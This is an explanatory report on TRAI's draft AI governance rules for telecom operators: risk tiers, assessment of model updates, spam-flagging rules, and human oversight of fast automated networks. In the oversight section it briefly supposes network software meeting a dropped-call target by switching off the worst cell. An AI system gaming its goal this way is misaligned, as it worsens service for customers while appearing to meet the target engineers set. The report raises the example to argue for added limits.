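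Eight months after the purchase, the vendor installs version 3.2 over a weekend and describes it as a performance improvement. This operator had not insisted on a right to refuse updates. On Monday evening, its monitoring shows that dropped calls have risen from 0.5% to 0.9%. Engineers take two hours to trace the problem to the new version and restore the old one.

A new version of the model is a modification on any ordinary reading, so the operator should have assessed it beforehand. That duty belongs to the operator even though the vendor made the change, and not knowing about the update would probably be a weak excuse, since the operator signed a contract allowing it. The operator would have to record and investigate the incident, and report it to TRAI if it was severe enough. The committee would then have to prevent a recurrence, most obviously by blocking automatic updates and renegotiating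 the contract. Without a compensation clause, the operator might also have to sue the vendor to recover any losses.

Other changes are harder to classify. Some models retrain themselves every night on the day's traffic, and a strict reading would require three assessments each time. An engineer who adjusts the threshold at which a model classifies a base station as overloaded changes only one number, but could alter service for thousands of people. A model can also get worse because people's habits have changed, even though nobody has modified it. TRAI's 2023 recommendations already included refinement after deployment in the life cycle of an AI system.

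Under the European Union's AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. TRAI could adopt a similar test and let operators assess a range of expected changes in advance. The nightly retraining could then continue as long as the model's error rates stayed within limits the operator had already tested, but version 3.2 would have needed a new assessment before it reached the network.

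## How AI systems would be sorted into high, medium and low risk

The operator that bought the traffic-steering model placed it in the high-risk tier because a mistake could disrupt service across a whole area. Few people would disagree with that choice, but many other systems are harder to classify, and the draft, as reported, contains little guidance for operators on them.

### The three factors

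According to EconoTimes, an operator would weigh three things when it classifies a system:

- its significance to telecom networks and the provision of services
- financial and operational outcomes
- its potential effects on consumers

Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) lists the same factors in almost the same words. None of the press reports defines them, so for now operators can rely only on their ordinary meaning.

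A system's significance to the network depends mostly on what would stop working if it failed. Software that routes traffic through the core is far more significant than a tool that summarises maintenance reports. The financial and operational outcomes are presumably the operator's own. For instance, a model that recommends sites for new base stations could waste a lot of money without disrupting calls. Effects on consumers would include lost service, wrong bills and unfair refusals, which can be severe even if they affect only a few people.

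The factors overlap, since a failure that takes down a network also costs the operator money and harms its customers. The financial factor is slightly odd for a regulator to ask about, because an operator already has good reason to protect its own money, whereas a failed emergency call harms someone else.

All three factors concern how much damage a system could do. As reported, none of them covers how likely the system is to fail or how much it can do without a person's approval. An operator could perhaps consider approval under "potential effects", because an engineer who checks every recommendation will catch some of the bad ones. But if the operator rates a traffic model medium risk because engineers check its changes, and then moves most of those engineers to other work because of that rating, it removes the safeguard that justified the rating.

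Risk managers in banks avoid this by separating inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. TRAI could tell operators to classify systems by inherent risk. A model with no technical means of changing the network could still get a lower tier, since staffing changes would not give it that power.

### Who chooses the tier

The operator would classify its own systems under its board-approved AI policy. The press reports don't specify who in the company would make the decision or whether TRAI could overrule it. They also don't mention thresholds, weights or a rule for combining the three factors.

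Kumar gives two examples, both easy cases. An operator could classify a system that manages network traffic as high risk, because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine queries may belong in a lower tier. It is unclear whether these examples come from TRAI's draft or are Kumar's own.

TRAI's 2023 recommendations gave examples of high-risk and low-risk uses in a "suggestive matrix", according to Deloitte's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*. A similar matrix for telecom would probably help operators more than a longer definition of each factor.

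Operators would also have to decide what counts as one system. A network automation platform might contain 30 models, each adjusting one setting. An operator would almost certainly classify the whole platform as high risk, but if it classified the models separately, many could be rated low risk even though together they control the same network.

The reported wording also doesn't make clear whether an operator should measure an AI product's significance relative to its own network or by the number of people the product affects. An internet provider with 5,000 customers might run its whole network with one product, while Jio might use the same product in a single district and affect far more people.

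### How the rule for combining factors changes the tier

Operators that agree on all the facts could still choose different tiers. In a hypothetical example, an operator scores each factor from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious) and averages the scores. It places a system in the medium tier if the average is 1.5 or more, and in the high tier if it is 2.5 or more.

The system estimates the location of a person calling the emergency services, so that an ambulance can find them. It scores 1 for significance to the network, because calls go through without it, and 1 for financial and operational outcomes. It scores 3 for effects on consumers, because someone could die if the ambulance goes to the wrong street. The average is (1 + 1 + 3) / 3, or 1.67, so the system is medium risk.

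A second operator gives the system the same scores but classifies it by the highest one, which makes it high risk. A third operator thinks its main duty is to keep the network running, so it gives the network 50% of the weight, money 30% and consumers 20%. Its weighted average is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6, or 1.4, which makes the system low risk. All three operators are honest, and each could defend its method to its board.

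| Scores (network, money, consumers) | Simple average | Highest score decides | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3 | 1.67: medium | high | 1.4: low |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33: low | medium | 1.5: medium |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2.33: medium | high | 2.5: high |
| 3, 3, 2 | 2.67: high | high | 2.8: high |

The simple average and the highest-score rule give the same tier for only nine of the 27 possible combinations of scores. Averaging rates four combinations as high risk, while the highest-score rule rates 19 that way. Real systems would not be spread evenly across the combinations, partly because the factors overlap, so operators would probably disagree less often than these counts suggest. They would disagree most about systems that score high on only one factor.

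Averaging works badly for those systems because a low score on one factor offsets a high score on another. For example, an error that delays an ambulance may cost the phone company nothing, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the person waiting. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but it could put so many systems in the high tier that the committee could no longer use the label to decide which to review first.

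A compromise would be to classify a system as high risk if it scores 3 for either the network or consumers, and to use the average score for all other systems. That would make 15 of the 27 combinations high risk. A system that threatened only the operator's finances could reach the medium tier, but not the high one.

Even under a common rule, one operator might give a 2 where another gives a 3. If operators also had to record their scores and reasons, TRAI could at least see where they disagreed.

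### A low-risk system can cause a critical incident

The draft also has a separate scale for incidents, with four levels of severity: critical, high, moderate and low. An operator assigns a system's risk tier before anything has gone wrong, based on what the system could do, and rates an incident's severity afterwards, based on what happened. The overlapping labels can be confusing, because "high" is the top risk tier but the second-highest level of severity.

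Suppose an operator puts its customer service chatbot in the low tier because it only answers routine questions. One evening the network slows down, and the chatbot tells thousands of customers who ask for help to delete their eSIM, the digital version of a SIM card, and download it again. Of these, 50,000 can't complete the download and have no mobile service until the next day. That could well be a critical incident, even though the chatbot made no changes to the network.

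Conversely, a high-risk traffic model might make a bad decision at one base station at 3 a.m. and correct it four minutes later. The operator would have to record and investigate the incident, but would probably not have to report it to TRAI.

Reporting therefore depends on an incident's severity, and no press account links it to the system's risk tier. This makes sense, because customers who lose service are no better off if a low-risk system caused the outage. It also means an operator could not avoid reporting an incident because the system was rated low-risk.

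According to Free Press Journal, TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the four severity levels. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) describes a draft standard from TEC, the telecom department's technical body, for recording and classifying AI problems, including system failures, unexpected results and harm from automated decisions. TRAI could build on that standard, but it would still need to set thresholds, such as how many customers must lose service, and for how long, before an incident counts as critical.

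A serious incident may also show that a system was put in the wrong tier. After the eSIM failure, the operator should ask whether a chatbot that gives technical instructions to millions of people should have been classified as low risk. The reports don't mention a duty to reconsider the tier after an incident, but an operator could easily add one to its AI policy.

### What would depend on the tier

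Risk tiers normally exist so that dangerous systems face stricter rules than harmless ones. Lahoti, TRAI's chairman, seemed to have this purpose in mind in January 2026. Vision IAS's *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report, says TRAI favoured regulatory oversight for high-risk uses and self-regulation for low-risk ones. The Press Information Bureau (2025) also describes the parent guidelines' approach as risk-based and proportional, and says they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems.

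As reported, the draft would require the designated officer's approval, assessments before deployment, incident recording and operator accountability for every AI system, whatever its risk tier. Business Standard reports that all AI systems would also need appropriate human oversight under a predefined mechanism. This is broader than Lahoti's request in September, which concerned only high-impact systems.

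The press reports don't mention any duty that changes with the risk tier. The draft's full text may contain one, and the word "appropriate" allows lighter oversight of a chatbot than of a core network. But if the duties are the same for every system, it is unclear why operators should classify them.

Operators could set their own requirements for each risk tier. For example, an AI policy might require a live trial and a tested fallback for every high-risk system, but let a deputy approve a low-risk one after a short check. This would help the designated officer who faced 2,400 changes a year across 200 systems. If 20 of those systems were high risk and the officer personally handled only changes to those, that would leave 240 a year, or about one every working day.

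The tiers could also help TRAI, which can't examine every model in every network. It could ask each operator for a list of its high-risk systems and start with those. It could also notice if, for instance, three operators classified similar products as high risk and a fourth classified its own as low risk. After seeing how operators used the tiers, TRAI could attach duties to them.

There is a case for the same duties at every tier. Some systems classified as low-risk will turn out to be dangerous, as the chatbot did, and a basic check on all of them might catch a few. Operators would also have little reason to choose a tier that is too low, because it wouldn't reduce their work.

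Equal duties for every system would probably be a mistake. Paperwork for a tool that summarises reports would take staff time away from testing software that can switch off base stations. A small provider with two engineers would be affected most. It would be better to require a few basic duties for every system, such as listing it, naming someone responsible for it and recording its incidents, and full assessments only for the medium and high tiers.

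### The European Union's list

The European Union (EU) used a different method in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on high-risk ones. It requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and places almost no new duties on most of the rest. A Business Standard editorial noted that TRAI's 2023 recommendations referred to the EU's risk-based framework.

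A system can be high risk under the Act in two ways. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device or certain toys. Or its intended use can appear on a list in one of the Act's annexes, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring and the handling of emergency calls
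- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. In the EU, the provider of a system classified as high-risk must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight.

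These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The list is less precise than it looks, for example in telecom. In the Act's introductory text, safety components are those that protect infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". One example given is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A model that steers traffic through a mobile network is part of how the network runs, so on this reading it might not be a safety component, and the Act could leave out a system that Kumar uses as an example of high risk.

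A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the Act's definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A traffic model that overloads base stations could stop people from calling an ambulance. Components used solely for cyber security are easier to classify, because the Act's introductory text excludes them.

The EU also leaves some of the classification to companies. A system in one of the eight areas is not high risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that assessment first, but must document it and show it to the authorities if they ask. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

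Some evidence suggests that companies would struggle to apply the list. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found 18% to be high risk and 42% low risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. Critical infrastructure was one of the main areas of doubt. Legislators later changed the text, partly to make it clearer, so the share of unclear cases might be lower today. The European Commission was due to publish guidance with practical examples by February 2026, but missed the deadline.

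### A fixed list or the operator's own judgement

A list still has advantages. A vendor can read it before designing a product, and two operators that use the same product for the same purpose should assign it the same risk level. It is also harder for an operator to argue that a listed use is harmless than to adjust a score it gave itself. According to IANS, the official statement on the draft says the guidelines should ensure consistent implementation in the sector and increase clarity and predictability. Operators would not achieve that if each invented its own scoring method.

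Legislators have to write a list of uses long before most of the systems it will cover exist. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for listed uses will begin more than six and a half years later. Listing uses instead of technologies reduces this problem, because the list automatically covers any new kind of model used for a listed purpose. The Commission can also add uses within the eight areas without a new Act, though only through a formal procedure. TRAI could presumably revise its own guidelines more quickly.

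Operators that classify their own systems can account for local conditions that no list could cover. Energy-saving software that switches off radio equipment may do little harm in central Mumbai, where phones can usually connect to another base station nearby. In a Himalayan valley with only one base station, the same software could leave a village without service. An operator knows which of its sites lack a nearby alternative and can choose the risk tier accordingly.

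Combining the two methods seems best for telecom. TRAI could publish a short list of uses that are always high risk, such as software that can change the core network or affect emergency calls without a person's approval. Operators would classify everything else with a common scoring rule and record their reasons. They could place a system in a higher tier than the list required, but not in a lower one. TRAI could then review the list every year, using operators' incident reports to find uses it had missed.

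## Five telecom AI systems put to the test of classification

Kumar sensibly puts traffic management in the high tier and a routine chatbot in a lower one. But the type of product alone doesn't determine its tier, because operators can give the same product very different powers and use it in very different places.

### Traffic steering between cells

A cell is the area that one set of antennas covers, and most base stations serve several. A phone regularly measures the signals from nearby cells and reports them to the network. The network moves the phone from cell A to cell B when B's signal is stronger than A's by a set margin, for instance 3 decibels. Traffic-steering software adjusts these margins. If it predicts A will be crowded at six o'clock, it can change the margin to −3 decibels, so phones near the edge of A move to B even if B's signal is a little weaker.

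Suppose the software sets the margin to −3 dB in both directions. A phone on A that receives A and B equally well then qualifies to move to B, and then to move back. Engineers call this ping-pong, and each move carries a small risk of dropping the call. Someone adjusting cells by hand would probably notice the mistake after the first few cells, but software can repeat it in hundreds within minutes.

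TRAI chairman Lahoti said in March 2026 that AI was already enabling self-optimising networks, according to The Hitavada's *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced* (2026). Speakers at TRAI's January event discussed how traffic optimisation and fault prediction were helping Indian operators move towards "self-healing" networks. It is still unclear how many Indian cells such software controls.

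Software that steers traffic across a whole city belongs in the high tier because of its significance to the network. Kumar's example is sound, at least for software that acts alone. If the radio equipment blocked any change of more than 1 dB, the software could do much less damage, and an operator could reasonably argue for the medium tier.

### Switching cells off to save energy

A busy site often runs several cells on different frequencies over the same area. Low frequencies reach further and provide basic coverage, while higher ones add capacity. Energy-saving software predicts the site's traffic over the next hour or so. On a quiet night, it leaves the coverage cell running and switches off the capacity cells until traffic rises. Digital Watch reported from the February summit that Lahoti included energy saving among the benefits AI already brings to telecom networks.

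The usual failure is a bad forecast. If a train breaks down near the site at one in the morning and 800 passengers take out their phones, the remaining cell will be very slow until the others restart. A medium risk classification seems right for a failure of that kind.

The first two factors work badly, however, for the Himalayan valley if its only base station has a single cell. A cell with 300 customers means almost nothing to a national network or to the operator's revenue, so it would score low on both, and only the effect on consumers points to the high tier.

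An operator also can't rely on a fixed map to decide which cells are safe to switch off. If a flood cuts the power to neighbouring sites, a cell that others could cover for in the morning may be the only one working by evening. Traffic readings can mislead too, because they fall when people can't connect in a disaster. Software that treats the drop as low demand could switch off still more equipment.

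The operator could solve most of the problem by building a lock into the equipment to stop the software from switching off the last working cell in an area. The lock would have to check which neighbouring cells were working at that moment. With this lock, the medium tier would be defensible even in the valley.

### Labelling spam calls

Indian telemarketers are supposed to make promotional calls from numbers beginning with 140, and banks and government bodies use the 1600 series for service calls. Many spammers evade these rules by calling from ordinary ten-digit numbers. Operators' AI systems analyse the calling patterns of these numbers and flag suspicious ones, so the person called sees a warning.

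TRAI's *Quarterly Highlights of Action Against Unsolicited Commercial Communications (UCC)* (2026) reports that the operators' systems flagged 22.99 billion of 721.79 billion incoming calls from April to June 2026 (3.2%, or about 253 million a day), along with 1.44 billion text messages. The combined total fell from 24.43 billion to 19.9 billion in July to September, according to *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026). Spam complaints rose from 1.085 million to 1.529 million between the two quarters. The filters may have missed more spam, or people may have become more willing to complain.

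These figures count what the operators' own systems flagged and don't measure how often the systems were right. According to TRAI's report, the flags let customers choose whether to ignore a call or answer it with caution. Most of the hundreds of millions of spam calls a day that Lahoti described AI as blocking were therefore probably labelled but still rang.

A hypothetical spam filter screens 1 billion calls a day, 5% of which are spam. If it catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate calls, it will miss 2.5 million spam calls and flag 4.75 million legitimate ones each day.

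| | Spam calls | Legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 million | 4.75 million |
| Not flagged | 2.5 million | 945.25 million |

One flagged call in eleven is legitimate, even though the system wrongly flags only 0.5% of legitimate calls. This is because there are 19 legitimate calls for every spam call.

India's networks carry roughly 8 billion calls a day, about eight times as many as in the example. Real filters flag 3.2% of calls, compared with 5.2% in the example. If they had the same error rates as the hypothetical filter, the published 3.2% would mean that about 2.8% of calls were spam. The filters would then mislabel around 38 million legitimate calls a day, or about 15% of all the calls they flag. The true error rates could be much better or worse. Complaints can't reveal them, because they come from people who received spam, while a plumber whose calls carry a spam warning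 may never find out why customers have stopped answering.

This probably doesn't make the filter high-risk if it only labels calls. If a third of people ignored calls with a warning, about 1.6 million legitimate calls a day would go unanswered in the 1 billion-call example. Most of those callers will try again or send a message, but a few of the calls will matter a great deal, such as one from a hospital using an ordinary number. The harm to each person is usually small, but the number of people is very large, which points to medium risk.

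Blocking is worse than labelling because the phone never rings, so the person being called can't correct the mistake. An operator could reduce the damage by blocking only when the filter is nearly certain and labelling the less certain cases. If a stricter setting caught 70% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.01% of legitimate calls, it would block 35 million spam calls and 95,000 legitimate ones a day. Even so, those 95,000 blocked calls would be hard to justify in the medium tier if some were urgent.

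### TRAI's 2026 rules on AI-flagged spammers

On 27 February 2026, TRAI extended the use of these flags well beyond warnings by directing operators to share them with one another within hours and act against suspected spammers even if nobody had complained. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) says the aim is to overcome the limits of a complaint-driven system. After operators raised concerns, TRAI did not explicitly require them to block suspected numbers, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform*.

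On 13 March it proposed putting AI detection into its regulations on commercial communications. Telangana Today (2026) reported that a violator could lose every connection, including those never used for spam. COAI (2026), the submission of the Cellular Operators Association of India, reproduces the proposed procedure:

1. The operator that receives a suspicious call flags the caller's number and passes it to the caller's own operator within two hours.
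2. The caller's operator notifies the caller, and uses its customer records to identify them to the other operators.
3. All the operators check whether they have flagged other numbers belonging to the same sender in the previous ten days.
4. If they have flagged five or more in total, they act against the sender.

The action would become stricter each time. The first time, the operator would verify the sender's identity again. The second time, it would do so in person, and if the details didn't match or it found misuse, every operator would bar all the sender's outgoing services for 15 days. After that, the penalties could be heavier.

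TRAI adopted the amendment on 18 September. Aulakh (2026), in *Trai Targets Spam Calls From Apps*, describes the same threshold of five numbers in ten days and a similar sequence, from identity checks to disconnection. But Rakshit Kumar, in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*, reports that the 15-day bar applies from the first violation, and that repeat offenders are disconnected for a year and blacklisted. The difference matters because in the March version somebody visits the sender before any bar, which would expose many of the filter's mistakes.

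Most people have fewer than five phone numbers, so AI flags alone shouldn't trigger action against them. They could still face action if three customers complained and the filter had also flagged them. Aulakh reports that the earlier threshold was five complaints.

For a small business, the five-number rule gives less protection than it seems to. A clinic might use five lines for appointment reminders, under a filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate numbers over ten days. If the errors were independent, the chance of all five lines being flagged would be one in ten billion. But the clinic uses all its lines in the same way, so a filter that mistakes one for a spammer's will probably mistake the others too, and the real chance could be close to one in a hundred.

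The operators themselves raised the problem of false positives. COAI wrote that acting on every flag could cause hardship to legitimate customers, who now depend on their phones for banking, payments and government services. It also expected worried customers to overwhelm call centres, and asked TRAI to limit action to high-confidence cases. COAI is not neutral, since it argues in the same submission that operators should not be penalised at all for other people's spam. But operators also have good reason to praise their own filters, so their warning deserves some weight.

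Between April and June, operators barred or disconnected about 184,000 numbers and lines after complaints. Yet in roughly one week at the end of June, they sent warnings to 243,000 suspected senders identified by their AI systems, according to TRAI. Not all of these senders would meet the five-number threshold, but if they all did and 2% were legitimate, almost 5,000 innocent senders would face an investigation.

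The amendment also introduced an appeal mechanism for consumers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026). If TRAI published how many appeals succeed, the figure could provide some of the missing evidence about errors, though it would be too low because some people with a good case won't appeal.

A filter that can trigger a bar on all of a company's outgoing calls belongs in the high tier, unless a person must confirm each case first and has enough time to do so properly. An operator that rated its filter medium in August because it only labelled calls should have reassessed that rating in September, even though the software had not changed.

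### Identity checks and fraud flags

When someone buys a SIM card, software can compare a live photograph of the customer with the one on their identity document. It scores how similar the faces are and accepts the customer if the score is above a threshold. Fraud detection continues after the sale. A model might detect one face used to register 40 SIM cards under different names, or a SIM that moves between a dozen handsets in a day, and either alert an employee or suspend the service. Jio and Airtel use AI for both purposes, though Free Press Journal gives no numbers.

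With a strict threshold, the software will reject genuine customers whose document photographs are old or blurred, but with a loose one it may accept an impostor. The impostor could then get a replacement SIM for somebody else's number and receive the one-time passwords for that person's bank account. An operator can't make both errors rarer just by moving the threshold, so it needs a better model, better photographs or a second check.

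India had 1.348 billion telecom subscriptions in June 2026. Wrongly suspending one in 10,000 would cut off about 135,000. Those customers would have trouble paying for things or logging in to their bank, and they couldn't easily ring the helpline. The Pioneer reported that Lahoti warned in his September speech that wrongly identifying legitimate customers as harmful could disrupt their service or deny them access. He said automated risk classification needs appropriate thresholds, safeguards and review.

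On the three factors, this system resembles the emergency-location service that three honest operators placed in three different tiers. Suspending a customer does not disrupt the network and loses the operator very little money, but it may cut the customer off from most of daily life. The system should be classified as high risk whenever it can suspend service by itself. A version that only sends cases to employees, and has no technical means of suspending anyone, could be medium risk.

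The new spam rules make this more pressing, because a spam flag can now lead to a fresh identity check. If an operator used face-matching software for that check, one AI system could wrongly suspect a customer and a second could wrongly reject the customer's photograph. The operator might have rated each system medium risk, assuming that something else would catch its errors.

### The customer-service chatbot

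A simple chatbot matches the customer's question to one of a few hundred standard questions and gives a prepared answer. Newer ones use a language model to write a reply from the operator's help pages, and can use other software, for instance to look up a bill. Kumar lists customer service among the areas where telecom companies increasingly use AI, but it is unclear how many customers in India deal with a chatbot.

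The chatbot usually belongs in the low tier if it can only answer questions. The eSIM example showed that bad advice can also do serious harm, so an operator might prefer the medium tier for a chatbot that gives technical instructions.

Letting the chatbot change a customer's tariff adds a financial risk, because it might mistake a question about a plan for a request to buy it. One mistake would cost very little, but a fault that moved 100,000 customers to a plan costing ₹50 more a month would overcharge them by a total of ₹5 million each month. A medium risk rating is reasonable because the operator could find the changes in its records and refund the money. It could also require customers to confirm any change by text message.

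Blocking a SIM is harder to classify because speed matters. If a chatbot makes someone whose phone has just been stolen wait for an employee, the thief has more time. But a stranger who knows a customer's name and date of birth might persuade the chatbot to block a phone that nobody has stolen. The customer would then lose calls, payments and passwords until the operator restored the service.

An operator could let the chatbot block a SIM but leave unblocking and replacement to an employee. A wrong block is disruptive but temporary, whereas a wrong replacement can give a criminal control of someone's bank account. With that limit and a quick way to restore service, a medium-risk rating would be defensible for a chatbot that can block one SIM at a time, but one that can issue replacements should be rated high risk.

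Adding a permission like this might take a developer an afternoon, and customers would see the same chat window as before. Operators could easily miss the change if they reviewed risk tiers only when buying a new chatbot.

### Which cases the factors settle

The three factors are enough to classify the systems at either end of the risk scale. Software that can disrupt a city's network is high risk, and a chatbot that only answers routine questions is low risk or close to it. The factors are also enough for the energy saver once the operator knows whether an area has another working cell.

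The risk tier for fraud flags depends on how an operator combines the factors, because a few people suffer serious harm while the network and the company suffer almost none. TRAI could settle these cases by setting a rule for combining the factors.

Spam labelling would remain a matter of judgement even then. An operator has to decide how many unanswered calls are as bad as one customer losing service, and the three factors provide no way to work that out. Medium seems right for a filter that only labels calls, but someone who thinks millions of small mistakes a day add up to serious harm could reasonably choose high.

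In most of these cases, the tier depended on the most harmful action the system could take without a person's approval. If TRAI publishes a list of high-risk uses, the list should therefore name actions such as disconnecting a customer, issuing a replacement SIM or switching off the last cell in an area. Operators could record which of these actions each system can take, and reclassify the system whenever its permissions, its location or the rules around it change.

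## What human oversight requires in an automated network

The third main duty in TRAI's draft is human oversight, which is meant to ensure that people can supervise and correct AI systems. This is fairly simple for a chatbot but much harder in a network where software changes settings faster than anyone can read them.

### Which systems need oversight

The draft emphasizes oversight of all AI systems, as the Press Trust of India report in Jagran also notes, which goes further than Lahoti's September request about high-impact ones. EconoTimes doesn't mention a limit to any risk tier either. Lahoti spoke six weeks before the draft, so the speech can't narrow the draft's wording, and operators should not assume that only their high-risk systems need oversight.

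The two positions may be closer than they look, because Free Press Journal says oversight is meant to minimise the risks of automated decision-making. A tool that summarises maintenance reports makes no decisions about the network, so it may be enough that the employee who reads a summary can check the original. Business Standard mentions a "predefined mechanism", which suggests that operators must arrange oversight in advance. An operator presumably couldn't argue afterwards that its engineers would have stepped in somehow.

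The press reports contain little about what overseers must be able to do. Kumar comes closest, describing a duty to monitor and intervene. Taken literally, that duty covers only one of several ways to oversee software.

### Four forms of oversight

An operator can choose between four main forms of oversight, or combine them:

- Prior approval: the system proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
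- Live supervision: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- Preset limits: people decide in advance which actions the system may take, and other software or equipment blocks the rest.
- Later review: people examine decisions that the system has already carried out, then correct the system, the damage or both.

Engineers often call prior approval "human in the loop" and live supervision "human on the loop".

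An operator could use all four kinds of oversight on energy-saving software. An engineer might approve each plan to switch off cells in a new district, watch a live map of the cells that are off, and install a lock that stops the software from switching off the last working cell in an area. The next morning, colleagues could compare the software's overnight decisions with customer complaints.

Each form of oversight catches different errors. Approval catches only mistakes that a person can see in the proposal. An engineer who approves a shutdown at midnight can't foresee that a train will break down nearby at one. Supervision allows the engineer to respond to the breakdown, but only if they act in time to prevent harm. Limits work however fast the system acts, but only against mistakes that somebody anticipated. Review can uncover other mistakes, but only after they have affected customers.

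Human approval differs from supervision in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a fraud system suspends a customer's SIM after ten minutes unless an employee objects. If the employee is at lunch, the customer loses service. The operator's AI policy should therefore describe this as supervision with a delay, not human approval, even though every case is sent to an employee.

### Lahoti's two questions

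Oversight is of little use without overrides and fallbacks. An override is a person's reversal of an AI system's decision. A fallback keeps a service running when its AI function fails or someone switches it off. Lahoti's two questions in September were, in effect, whether operators have a quick override and a working fallback.

An operator can have an override without a fallback. If it has deleted its old traffic-steering software, it may still be able to correct one bad setting by hand, but it can't replace the model when the model fails across a whole city. Another operator might be able to turn off its entire spam filter but not clear one plumber's number, so it would have to choose between leaving the plumber's calls flagged and removing the warnings from millions of spam calls.

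To override an automated system quickly, someone has to notice the error, work out which system caused it and decide to act, and then the network has to recover. In the hypothetical vendor update that raised dropped calls on a Monday evening, engineers needed two hours, and restoring the old version was probably the shortest step. When an operator wrongly suspends a customer's SIM, the slowest step may be reporting the problem, because the phone no longer works. The customer needs a shop, a website or another way to reach an employee who can restore the service.

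Running the network without the AI can become harder over time, because an operator may come to depend on the extra capacity the AI creates. Suppose a city's network can carry 100 units of traffic at the busiest hour with fixed settings and 115 with AI steering. While demand peaks at 95, the fixed settings are a good fallback. The operator then postpones building new base stations, and demand grows to 110. Engineers can still return to the fixed settings, but the network would then be unable to carry all the traffic at the busiest hour. An operator should therefore test its fallback against current demand.

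### Networks that act faster than people

The TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps people monitor the network, while they do everything else |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Runs some tasks by itself on certain equipment, under certain conditions |
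| 3 | Conditional | Notices changing conditions and adjusts particular parts of the network to them |
| 4 | High | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Full | Runs all services and all parts of the network by itself |

An operator can be at different levels for different tasks, such as level 4 for saving energy and level 2 for repairing faults. The levels measure how much the software does by itself, not how much harm it could do, so they can't replace the draft's risk tiers. They are still a good guide to which form of oversight is possible. Up to level 2, people make most decisions and can often approve changes one at a time. By level 4, the software makes most decisions, and people mainly set its goals.

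Software can meet a badly chosen goal and still make service worse. For example, if engineers set a target of keeping dropped calls below 0.5%, the software could lower the rate by switching off the worst cell, because a cell that carries no calls can't drop any. The engineers would also need to set a limit on lost coverage.

In open radio networks, where operators combine equipment from different companies through standard connections, a person can have very little time to act. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers, writes the specifications and divides control into three loops. In each loop, software measures the network, adjusts it and measures again.

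The fastest loop takes less than 10 milliseconds and decides things like which phone transmits next. A second loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and can move phones between cells or reduce interference. The slowest loop takes at least a second and often much longer. Operators use it to train models and set policies for the faster software.

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and far longer to judge whether a phone should move to another cell. This means nobody can approve individual decisions in the two faster loops, or react in time to stop one.

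The number of decisions is as much of an obstacle. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 cells, software that makes one decision per cell per second makes 864 million a day. At 30 seconds each, checking a day's decisions would take employees 7.2 million hours, or 900,000 eight-hour shifts. Spam filtering has the same problem. Indian operators flagged about 253 million calls a day from April to June 2026, and checking them all at that speed would take about 264,000 shifts a day.

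Reviewers could feasibly check a random sample of one decision in 100,000, which would mean 8,640 checks a day, or nine shifts. If one decision in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 86,400 harmful decisions a day, but the sample would contain fewer than one of them on average and would have about a 42% chance of containing none. Random checks are useful for finding common errors. To find rarer ones, reviewers should start with decisions that came just before a complaint or a sudden drop in service.

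People can also control fast decisions through the slow loop. In the O-RAN design, software in the slow loop can send policies to the loop below it, such as one that keeps a hospital's devices off a cell that often gets crowded. An engineer can spend a day examining such a policy before approving it, and it will then govern a very large number of fast decisions. Under the same design, base stations should keep serving phones if the controller that runs the middle loop fails, though they may lose functions that depend on the controller.

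### Overseeing a fast network function

For traffic steering, people have to do most of their oversight before the software acts. Limits on what it may change are probably the most useful safeguard. In the earlier ping-pong example, the software set the margin between two cells to −3 decibels (dB) in both directions, so phones kept moving back and forth. An engineer approving changes one at a time could easily accept both margins, because each looks reasonable alone. Requiring the two margins for any pair of cells to add up to at least 2 dB would prevent this mistake. The software could still use −3 dB from A to B if it used at least 5 dB from B to A, and phones would move to B without coming straight back.

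The operator needs to limit the size of each change, the range within which a margin can move, and the number of cells that can change at once. Without a permitted range, software that can change a margin by only 1 dB at a time, but does so every second, can still move it by 10 dB in ten seconds.

When the software reaches a limit, it can keep the existing setting and refer the decision to an engineer. If this happened for one decision in a million, the 10,000-cell network would refer 864 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take one engineer about one shift.

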